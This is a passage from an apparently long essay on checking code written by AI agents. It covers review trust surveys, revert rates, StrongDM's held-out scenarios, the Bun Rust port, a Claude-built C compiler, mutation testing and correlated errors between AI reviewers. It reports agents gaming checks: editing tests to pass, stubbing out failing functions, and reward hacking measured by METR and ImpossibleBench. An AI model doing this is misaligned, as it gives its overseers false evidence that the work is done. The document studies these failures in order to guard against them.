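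Reviewers say it matters a great deal whether a person or an AI wrote a change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in the AI-written ones. Respondents also relied on different evidence for the two kinds of change. The most common reason to approve a human's change was that tests covered the risky behaviour, chosen by 41.0%, while 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For an AI's change, 55.2% chose their own reasoning and 23.8% chose tests. If one part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 43.9% would block an AI's change and 19.4% would block a human's.

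*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) offers similar evidence. For all eight kinds of change it asked about, respondents were less willing to accept AI-written revisions that had passed the automatic checks, though the order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated the gap.

Reviewers' behavior only partly matches this. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, and found that AI-authored changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Some of that may be extra care. But silent approvals also multiplied at the same company, and the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' data approved agent-written changes more readily over time. Many people probably hold AI-written code to a higher standard when asked about it, but lack the time to apply that standard to everything in the queue.

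Code review also misses harmful actions an agent takes while writing the code. An agent can delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving a trace in the proposed change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of careful reviewers often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely.

### What a flat revert rate can show

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly even as output doubled and human review decreased. If reviewers were letting many more defects through, one might expect that share to rise.

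They also describe the merge rate, the share of proposed changes that the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85% and the share that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. As He and colleagues point out, the merge rate is a poor guide to quality when review has become lenient or automatic.

The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after the merge. If agents had begun to break the product several times as often, engineers would have noticed many of the failures and reverted the changes that caused them, and such a jump would be hard to miss among 196,212 changes. The flat rate therefore counts against the most alarming prediction, that quality collapses as soon as people read less of the code.

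Reverts are much weaker evidence about ordinary defects. A defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The customer who paid $100 for a $100 basket may never learn that she was owed a discount. If she complains, an engineer will replace "greater than" with "at least" and keep the rest of the function, and the company's records will show a bug fix and no revert.

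He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company reached in April 2026, each developer was producing 2.6 times as many bug-fix changes as before and 1.8 times as many changes overall. They can't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones that agents had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison excludes fixes by other people and defects that took longer to surface.

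The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays stable. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, more slowly than changes as a whole. He and colleagues conclude that their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out hidden defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain. To find out how much its reviewers were missing, a company would need to look more carefully at changes it had already accepted, for example by having engineers re-review a random sample.

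### A weak check that fails differently

This evidence may mean that human review is too weak to be the safeguard. Reviewers miss more when code is complex, and one company's reviewers did no more close reading when the number of changes tripled. A team that relies on review anyway may test less carefully because its members assume somebody is reading the code.

Even a reviewer who catches few defects can be worth having if the tests miss those defects. Suppose that tests catch 80 of every 100 defective changes. A reviewer who would catch 60 of the 100 adds nothing if the tests also catch all 60, and 20 defective changes still escape. If the reviewer instead catches 60% of the 20 that the tests miss, only eight escape. A reviewer who catches just 20 of the 100 would stop every escape if those were the 20 that the tests miss. A team deciding whether to keep human review therefore needs to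 know the reviewers' detection rate on defective changes that have passed the tests, which can be very different from their overall rate.

Human reviewers and tests may miss different problems. A test compares the program's behaviour with a written expectation, but a reviewer may know things that nobody wrote down. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 40.5% of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve mentioned missing project context, such as business rules, earlier decisions and undocumented constraints. If nobody told the agent that the shop never discounts gift cards, the discount function could pass every test, and a reviewer who knew the business could still reject it.

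This benefit depends on the reviewer thinking about the change rather than clicking "approve" once the tests pass. The reviewer can also make the same mistake as the agent, for instance by accepting "greater than 100" as a correct implementation of "orders of $100 or more".

Older evidence also favours keeping some review. In a 2015 paper on three open-source systems, Bavota and Russo cite research finding that parts of a program with a high share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. Teams that review thoroughly may also test thoroughly, so review may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern is consistent with review catching some defects before release.

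The two readings are compatible if they apply to different changes. Human review can't be the main safeguard for every change at the volumes agents now produce, but it can still add protection where the tests are least informative. The difficulty is choosing those changes. If 300 of 3,000 changes are defective, a tired reviewer who skims them all and detects 40% of the defects catches 120. A fresh reviewer who reads a random 1,000 and detects 60% of the defects in them catches only about 60. To match the skimmer, the fresh reviewer's 1,000 changes would have to include 200 of the 300 defective ones. Reviewing fewer changes more carefully is therefore worthwhile only if the team can predict fairly well where the defects are, or at least where they would do the most harm, such as in the function that charges the customer's card.

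## Tests as the condition for acceptance

If nobody has time to read a change closely, a team can accept it if it passes its tests. The online shop did this with its discount function, and a wrong price reached a customer. How well this works depends on what the tests cover, who worked out the expected answers, and whether the agent could tamper with the tests or the answers.

### StrongDM's software factory

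In July 2025 three people at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who can use which computer systems, started a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), StrongDM's chief technology officer and one of the three, describes how they work in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Agents start from a specification and descriptions of how the product should behave, then write, run and revise code until it behaves as described. McCarthy calls this a software factory, and says that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI models has room for improvement.

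The team began without tests and made little progress. Adding tests helped, but the agents soon took shortcuts and wrote code that satisfied a narrow test without doing the job. The agents could also edit any test stored with the code. If an agent changes a failing test to match its code, the test passes, but this shows only that the test and the code agree.

StrongDM's answer was to write what it calls *scenarios*, each of which describes something a user does from beginning to end. In a scenario for the shop, a customer might fill a basket worth exactly $100, go to the checkout and pay $90. This tests the whole shop as a customer would use it, however the agent wrote the discount function. StrongDM often stores its scenarios outside the codebase as *held-out scenarios*, which are tests of behaviour that the coding agents can't see while they write the code. The idea comes from machine learning,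 where developers test a model on examples they kept out of its training, so that it can't succeed by memorising the answers. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares holding out scenarios to hiring an outside team to test a product aggressively, which is expensive but effective.

A scenario loses some of this value each time its result goes back to the agent. If the agent learns that the $100 basket fails, it can fix that case and still mishandle a $100 basket with a coupon. After many rounds, the code may fit the scenarios as narrowly as it would have fitted visible tests. StrongDM's agents revise their code until it converges. McCarthy doesn't say how much they learn about each failure, or whether the team holds back some scenarios for a final check.

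Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can go well on one run and badly on the next. The team therefore switched from checking whether all tests pass to measuring *satisfaction*, the share of observed runs across all scenarios that would likely satisfy the user. A language model can judge the runs.

Suppose the shop runs 40 scenarios 25 times each and the judge approves 975 of the 1,000 runs, for a satisfaction score of 97.5%. Many scenarios might fail occasionally, or the $100 basket might fail every time while the other 39 always work. These problems need different repairs, so the shop would have to look at each scenario's score as well as the total. It would also have to decide which failures matter most, because the total counts a wrong charge and a slow page equally. The judge's mistakes also affect the score. If a tenth of the runs are bad and the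 judge approves half of those, satisfaction comes out at 95% when it should be 90%.

### Simulated services

The team was building a product to manage permissions across services such as Okta, which handles employee logins, and Slack, a messaging service. Testing against the real services would have been slow and costly because they limit how many requests a customer can send. Some failures would also have been dangerous or impossible to provoke on a live system. StrongDM therefore built working copies of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services, which it calls a Digital Twin Universe. StrongDM can run thousands of test scenarios an hour against these copies. In a demonstration that Willison saw, a stream of simulated employees with Okta accounts, who would soon need access to various systems, introduced themselves in a simulated Slack.

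Agents wrote the copies too, working from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the copies this way, checked them against client libraries, the packages that connect a programmer's software to a service. He aimed for copies that worked perfectly with the most popular libraries. This is a good check because people wrote those libraries for the real services, so they are unlikely to reflect an agent's misreading of the documentation. But it covers only the behaviour that the libraries rely on. If the real Okta rejects a request that the copy accepts, every scenario can pass and the product can still fail for a customer.

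Everything public about how well this works comes from the company and from Willison, who visited in October 2025 with a small group of invited guests. The team was three months old and already had working demonstrations. Their accounts show that a small team can build substantial software this way, including a 32,000-line system for storing agents' conversations, which the team released publicly. But neither the company nor Willison reports how many defects reached users or compares the results with StrongDM's earlier way of working, so we can't tell how often the software is wrong. Willison also calculates that $1,000 a day comes to about $20,000 a month for each engineer, and says the approach would interest him far less at that price.

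Roy (2026) gives figures for a similar approach in *The Kitchen Loop*. Over seven weeks, agents made at least 1,094 merged changes to two systems. Roy reports zero *regressions*, cases where something that used to work stops working, but he relied on an automatic check that could have missed some. He was also evaluating his own system.

In one case Roy describes, 38 unit tests passed while the feature they covered did not work at all. He now has a separate agent, which is given no information about how the feature was built, try to use it by following sealed instructions. For software that handles digital currency, the system carries out a transaction on a copy of the blockchain, the public ledger that records ownership, and checks that the account balances changed correctly. The agent that wrote the code can't fake those balances, but someone still has to know what they should be.

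### Checking a translation against the original

Working out the right answers is much easier when an established program already produces them. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its command-line tool is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must write the code that releases memory the program has finished with. Mistakes in that code had caused a long series of crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

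In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025. He now works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models. He therefore has an interest in the result, but anyone can download the new version and report bugs.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the tests exercise Bun from the outside and work the same whether Bun is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents translated 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the work started, all tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner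 merged the new version on 14 May. The models cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

Before merging, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. He had reason to check, because when he earlier told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He noticed because he was watching the output closely, and he changed the instructions.

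The Bun port also relied on more than tests. Separate instances of Claude reviewed the translation as it progressed, and Sumner read a lot of the Rust side by side with the Zig. Much of the port's success is due to the test suite, but we can't tell from his account how the port would have turned out without that review.

### Defects that a million checks missed

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions in the port, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an *assertion*, a statement that something should be true at that point in the program. Zig runs the code in an assertion in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent runs it only in the debugging version, so the file was never added in the version that users get. As a result, the page stopped updating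 properly for some web developers when they edited their code. Tests on the debugging version could not have revealed this, because the file was still added there.

In another case, an agent wrote a placeholder value and left it in, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but apparently no test did.

More regressions appeared after Bun 1.4.0, the first official release in Rust. In its notes for version 1.4.1, published on 4 September, Bun labels at least 15 of the fixed bugs as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. In the notes, Bun doesn't say whether the translation caused these regressions. Other changes may have caused them, since Bun's announcement of 1.4 also lists many new features and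 more than 2,900 fixed issues. A day after 1.4.1, Bun released version 1.4.2 to fix two regressions that 1.4.1 had introduced.

The port also removed bugs. Sumner counted 128 that occurred in the last Zig version but not in the forthcoming Rust one. Results from Prisma, an outside company that makes database tools, support part of this. Its test program exceeded 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 repetitions on the old Bun. On a preview of the Rust version, it ran for 4,096 repetitions and peaked at about 118 megabytes. Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy. The 128 fixes don't simply cancel out the 19 regressions, because a user whose program stopped working is worse off however many other bugs were fixed.

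Tests can miss a defect even when they run the faulty code. Like C, Rust leaves the results of some operations undefined when a program breaks certain rules. Such a program may pass every test and then fail after a compiler update. The tool Miri runs Rust code slowly and reports when it breaks these rules. According to Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), the team set up Miri for selected parts of Bun a few days after the merge, and in the same change fixed a serious error in how the program referred to shared memory. The existing tests had all passed despite that error.

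### Checking a compiler against GCC

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. Sixteen agents worked for two weeks without internet access or step-by-step direction, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, which he wanted to be nearly perfect because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

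For ordinary C programs, he used existing compiler test suites, so many agents could work at once by taking different failures. Compiling Linux was harder. If the finished system failed to start, any of its many files could be responsible, and all 16 agents ended up working on the same bug.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established free compiler that he treated as always right. His program compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the system then worked, Claude's compiler had compiled its files correctly. If it didn't, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again. If one of 1,024 files is faulty, halving the set of suspects each time finds it in ten steps. This let different agents fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the program had to search for those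 as well.

The finished compiler built a working Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the collections. Carlini also reports that it failed on some programs and that its code ran slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. One early stage of starting Linux on a PC requires code smaller than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output was over 60, so it calls GCC for that stage. Toward the end of the project, new features and fixes frequently broke things that had worked.

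One of the first bug reports after publication was that the compiler failed on "Hello world", the short program most people write first when learning C, because it couldn't find standard files on the user's machine. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code, and Willison describes him as generally impressed. Lattner also thought some design choices served more to pass the tests than to make the compiler general.

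| | Bun in Rust | Claude's C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | About 780,000 lines by July | 100,000 lines |
| **Time and model cost** | 11 days, about $165,000 | Two weeks, just under $20,000 |
| **Oracle** | Bun's existing tests | Compiler test collections and GCC |
| **Result** | Every test passed | 99% passed in most collections; built Linux |
| **Known defects** | 19 regressions by July; at least 15 more in version 1.4.0, cause not stated | Could not compile every program; produced slow code; relied on GCC for one stage |

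A 99% pass rate is poor for a compiler, because a mistake in the compiler can end up in any program built with it. Carlini does not claim that his compiler is ready for use. He used to break into companies' software for a living, to find weaknesses before criminals did, and he writes that programmers releasing software they have never personally verified is a real concern.

Both projects had a trustworthy source of right answers before the agents started, which most software projects lack. The shop, for example, had no correct discount function to compare its own with. For new features, someone has to write the tests, and the team needs a way to tell whether those tests are any good.

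### Testing the tests

The usual measure is *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. It helps find code that no test touches, but tests with full coverage can still miss mistakes. The shop's two tests, with orders of $50 and $200, together run every line of its discount function, but they don't catch the error on a $100 order.

*Mutation testing*, one of the constraints that Martin placed on his agents in July, comes closer to measuring what a team wants to know. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the tests on them. A mutant survives if it passes every test, which shows that the tests don't detect the change. Here are four mutants of the discount function, with the prices they give for the two test orders.

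| Change | $50 order | $200 order | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | $50 | $180 | – |
| "Greater than" becomes "less than" | $45 | $200 | Yes |
| 0.9 becomes 0.8 | $50 | $160 | Yes |
| 100 becomes 101 | $50 | $180 | No |
| "Greater than" becomes "at least" | $50 | $180 | No |

The suite has full coverage but detects two of the four mutants, a mutation score of 50%. The last surviving mutant is the correct program. A programmer who investigates why it survived will see that no test uses an order of exactly $100, check the specification, and add a test that expects $90, which the original function fails.

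If an agent adds the test, it may repeat its misreading and expect $100. The original program would then pass, and the last mutant, which charges $90, would fail. The mutation score would rise to 75%, but fixing the bug would make the test fail. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes in the program's current behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right.

The method also can't reveal missing code. If the agent left out the shop's rule against discounting gift cards, the tool has no line to change. Some mutants survive for harmless reasons. If every price were in whole dollars, "greater than 100" and "at least 101" would mean the same thing, and no test could distinguish them. The method can also be slow. With a ten-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants, one computer would need about a week, though tools save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line.

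In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for one that breaks it. When the tool finds one, it usually tries simpler versions to give the programmer a small example to investigate. The shop might state that every order of at least $100 costs nine-tenths of its total, allowing for rounding. This rule replaces a long list of expected prices, and an agent gains little by writing special code for a few known test cases.

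But random inputs can miss a single bad value. There are 100,001 possible totals from $0 to $1,000, counting in cents, and the function is wrong for only one of them. If the tool tries 100 totals at random, it has about a one in a thousand chance of trying the bad one. Experienced testers therefore set the tool to focus on values near a threshold.

Stating a rule can also expose a problem in the specification. One seemingly obvious rule is that a larger order should never cost less than a smaller one. The tool would soon find that a $99 order costs $99 and a $109 order costs $98.10. The code does what the shop asked for, so the owner has to decide whether that is what the shop wants. A suite of ordinary examples might never have revealed the problem.

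*Fuzzing* is an extreme version of the same idea, in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of odd inputs and usually checks only that it does not crash. Since the port, Bun's developers have fuzzed its parsers, the parts that read code and settings files, around the clock. Sumner reports that 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes for bugs that the test suite had missed. Fuzzing for crashes would not find a wrong price, however, because the shop's function returns it without crashing.

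A team with a reference program can also compare the two programs' outputs on any input, without anyone working out the correct answers. But the reference program's mistakes then count as correct. The agents that translated Bun copied an off-by-one error from the Zig version, where it had gone unnoticed. It surfaced only because the leftover placeholder made the program reach that line.

### Tests that reject good code

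A failed test doesn't always mean the code is wrong. One of Bun's tests passed only if the program gave an error message when reading a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version would run out of memory on such a file. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so the test failed. An agent told to make every test pass might have made the program worse to do so.

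Such faults were common in the field's best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real problems on which Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents. Its tests come from the projects where the problems arose, and people had already checked the set for quality, which is why it is called "Verified". In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 problems all have sound tests.

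OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model may pass by reproducing a memorised solution. Roy cites a study that found a 23-point gap in accuracy between software projects that models had memorised and ones that were new to them. A company testing its own new features need worry less about memorised answers, but its tests can be just as wrong. If a test requires a particular error message that isn't in the specification, an agent has to guess the message or find it in the test.

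### Passing code that maintainers would turn down

Tests can also be correct but leave out much of what a project needs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with the judgement of people who knew the software. In August 2025 it reported on an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. About 38% of the attempts passed the human-written tests, but none of the changes METR examined was good enough to merge as it stood. Some did not fully work, and others lacked tests or documentation, or were badly written.

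In a larger study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to judge changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for disagreement among maintainers. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. They also used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

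How much this matters to a team like StrongDM's depends on why the maintainers objected. A team that never reads code may not mind a change that is hard to read, as long as later agents can still work with it. But a change that breaks another feature or solves only part of the problem harms users whether or not anyone reads the code. A test pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases, so METR's results can't be converted directly into a rate of escaped defects.

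### Security

Most tests check that a program does what it should in normal use, but security depends on what it does when someone tries to misuse it. StrongDM might have a scenario in which a new employee asks for access to the sales records and gets it. The scenario would pass even if anyone else in the company could open the records too. To catch that, someone has to think of adding a scenario in which a person without permission tries to open them.

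*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models build the server side of a web application, checks that it works, and then attacks it. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 200 requests for features that human programmers had once implemented insecurely. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. These tasks are harder than average by design, and both sets of results come from older models. They still show that code can work without being secure, so a team should not take a functional test suite as evidence of security.

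Even Bun's test suite apparently left many weaknesses undetected. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports that the developers patched 36 security issues in the week of the merge, but not whether the translation introduced them. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool.

A team can find some security weaknesses by writing tests from an attacker's point of view, for example by checking that a customer can't open another customer's order. Fuzzing and tools that search code for known dangerous patterns find others. But an attacker needs only one case that nobody thought of, so passing tests are weaker evidence that software is secure than that ordinary features, such as purchasing, work.

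### Passing without doing the task

An agent told to make the tests pass may do so without building what the user wanted. StrongDM ran into this in its first experiments, and Roy describes similar behaviour in his agents. Researchers call it *reward hacking*, because training rewards these models for success on measurable tasks. It differs from an honest mistake in that the agent searches for a weakness in the tests rather than passing a weak test by luck.

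How often models cheat to pass tests varies widely with the task. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of research-engineering tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a broader set. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating by changing tests to contradict the written instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass counted as a violation. GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time on one version of the tasks.

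That figure should be read as how often GPT-5 put the tests ahead of the specification when it could not satisfy both. It does not estimate how often the model cheated in ordinary work, where an agent can usually pass by doing the task properly. But such conflicts do occur in practice, because some tests are wrong. An agent that meets one of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified has to choose between following the specification and passing the test. If the team accepts changes based on whether they pass, the agent has to depart from the specification to get its change merged.

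*ImpossibleBench* also tried some remedies. Violations almost disappeared when the agents could not see the tests, which supports StrongDM's decision to keep scenarios out of its agents' reach. Preventing agents from editing the tests helped less, because an agent that can read a test can still write code to fit it. But an honest agent can learn from visible tests what has gone wrong, and Sumner's and Carlini's agents could hardly have done their work without them. A team can use both, with visible tests to guide the agent and hidden ones to decide whether to merge.

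Hidden tests won't catch a misunderstanding of the task that their author shares with the agent, which is a particular risk when both are copies of one model. A run of passes, even on sound tests, doesn't rule out rare failures, and showing that a failure rate is low takes far more passes than most people expect.

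## Using other models as independent checkers

A team can also give each change to a second language model to review the code or write tests for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI tool was already reviewing about 84% of changes by April 2026. A model can read every change in the queue without getting tired, but it is only useful if it catches mistakes that the first model makes. If both models misread "orders of $100 or more" as "greater than 100", the second will approve the faulty discount function.

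### What independence is worth

Mistakes that two producers or checkers make together more often than chance would predict are *correlated errors*. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a checker has a blind spot on 10% of tasks, meaning that it would overlook a defect there. If the blind spots have nothing to do with the agent's mistakes, the two coincide on a tenth of a tenth of the tasks, or 1%. More generally, if two events each have probability *p* and their correlation is *r*, the probability that both occur is

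*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The correlation is 0 if the events are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) uses the same division. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so the checker misses a defect on 5.5% of tasks instead of the 1% expected if the events were independent.

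The checker's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 45%, and at a correlation of 1 it would catch none of the agent's mistakes. The team might not notice the drop, because the checker would still catch 90% of planted defects if they were unrelated to the agent's habits.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in *N-version programming*, where several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run at once, and a voter selects the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed by too much. Predictions that this method would be very reliable assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

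In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million.

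Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Several students made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, but this fails in borderline cases because the computer rounds. Knight and Leveson thought that the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem and common misconceptions, and that none came from an unclear specification.

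Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and some of his former students blamed the result on the programmers' casual working methods, the small size of the problem and inadequate testing. They also cited a UCLA study in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They added that counting identical faults misses the point, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input, which is enough to defeat a vote. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with 20 other programs.

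Knight and Leveson had the better argument about independence, because their critics offered no statistical test of it. But they never claimed that voting was useless. In their data, voting in groups of three cut the average failure rate by about 94%, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, using the same specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Over a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131, which is a useful reduction but smaller than in the original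 experiment. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity behind the shared faults in their programs.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

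Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, these shared errors led it to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem. In a test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

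These percentages can't be used as *r* in the formula, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas *r* depends on how often both go wrong on the same task. They also come from multiple-choice questions, where many models can pick the same tempting wrong option. For code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) observes that earlier research measured how correct and how varied the programs were, but not whether they fail independently. A team therefore can't look up the correlation between its agent and its reviewer. It would have to collect defects its own agent has made and see how many the reviewer finds.

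### How many bugs AI reviewers find

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on code changes that had introduced real bugs, which people later found and fixed. The reviewers weren't told that the changes contained bugs. The test used 1,000 changes from public projects and 800 from private code at one large company. On the public changes, the best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. With Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, the figure was 47.7%.

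The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after it. The second result is more encouraging because those bugs had got past the projects' existing checks.

Reviewers did worse on the company's private code, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise without knowing more about the project. Large, mixed changes and bugs that depend on distant parts of the code were also harder. The public changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written many of them. A model may be worse at finding the kinds of mistakes that models make, and this benchmark doesn't separate those from human mistakes.

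The benchmark also does not count false alarms. Every change in it contains a known bug, and a reviewer is not penalized for making four mistaken comments alongside a correct one. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measured both missed faults and false alarms by asking five models whether short programs met their requirements. The models rejected many correct programs, and they rejected more when given more elaborate instructions. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6% or 7% of the faulty programs but rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones. Newer models may be better calibrated.

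False alarms matter because most changes are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are defective, and a reviewer objects to 72% of those and to 20% of the correct ones. It raises 72 justified objections and 180 false alarms, so fewer than three in ten objections are justified. If the acceptance rule blocks every change that draws an objection, agents will spend much of their time altering code that was already correct. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) therefore measures both the share of a reviewer's comments that are useful and the share of known defects the reviewer finds.

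Giving the AI's review comments to a person doesn't necessarily help either. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time.

### Rules the reviewer doesn't know

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular when the reviewer has no specification, because the reviewer can check the code only against the code itself. He wants teams to write scenarios that a tool can run, much like Martin's Gherkin tests, and rely on them to check behaviour. He tested the argument in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Models reviewed every function five times without a specification.

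The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as off-by-one errors, and Claude found all of them every time. Zietsman had expected otherwise, and he narrowed his claim to rules specific to a particular trade. In the second experiment, Claude always found three of the five bugs, found the fourth in four runs out of five, and never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between two known points. In an earlier attempt, comments in the code had stated the correct rules. Zietsman removed them when he realised that they amounted to a specification.

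His third experiment used reviewers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, although Amazon's also ran on an Anthropic model. Jets must carry 30 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 45, but one function swapped the two values. Google's Gemini found this error every time, and the others never did. Claude described the swapped values as correct in all five of its runs. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in all 20 runs.

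The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, and he says this gave them an unfair advantage. He also planted the bugs, so the experiments don't measure whether a reviewer shares the mistakes a coding agent makes by itself. They do show that a reviewer can easily miss a violation of a rule it wasn't given. A second model helps if it happens to supply the missing rule, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves. But no model could learn from public sources that the online shop never discounts gift cards.

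### A verifier that starts from the specification

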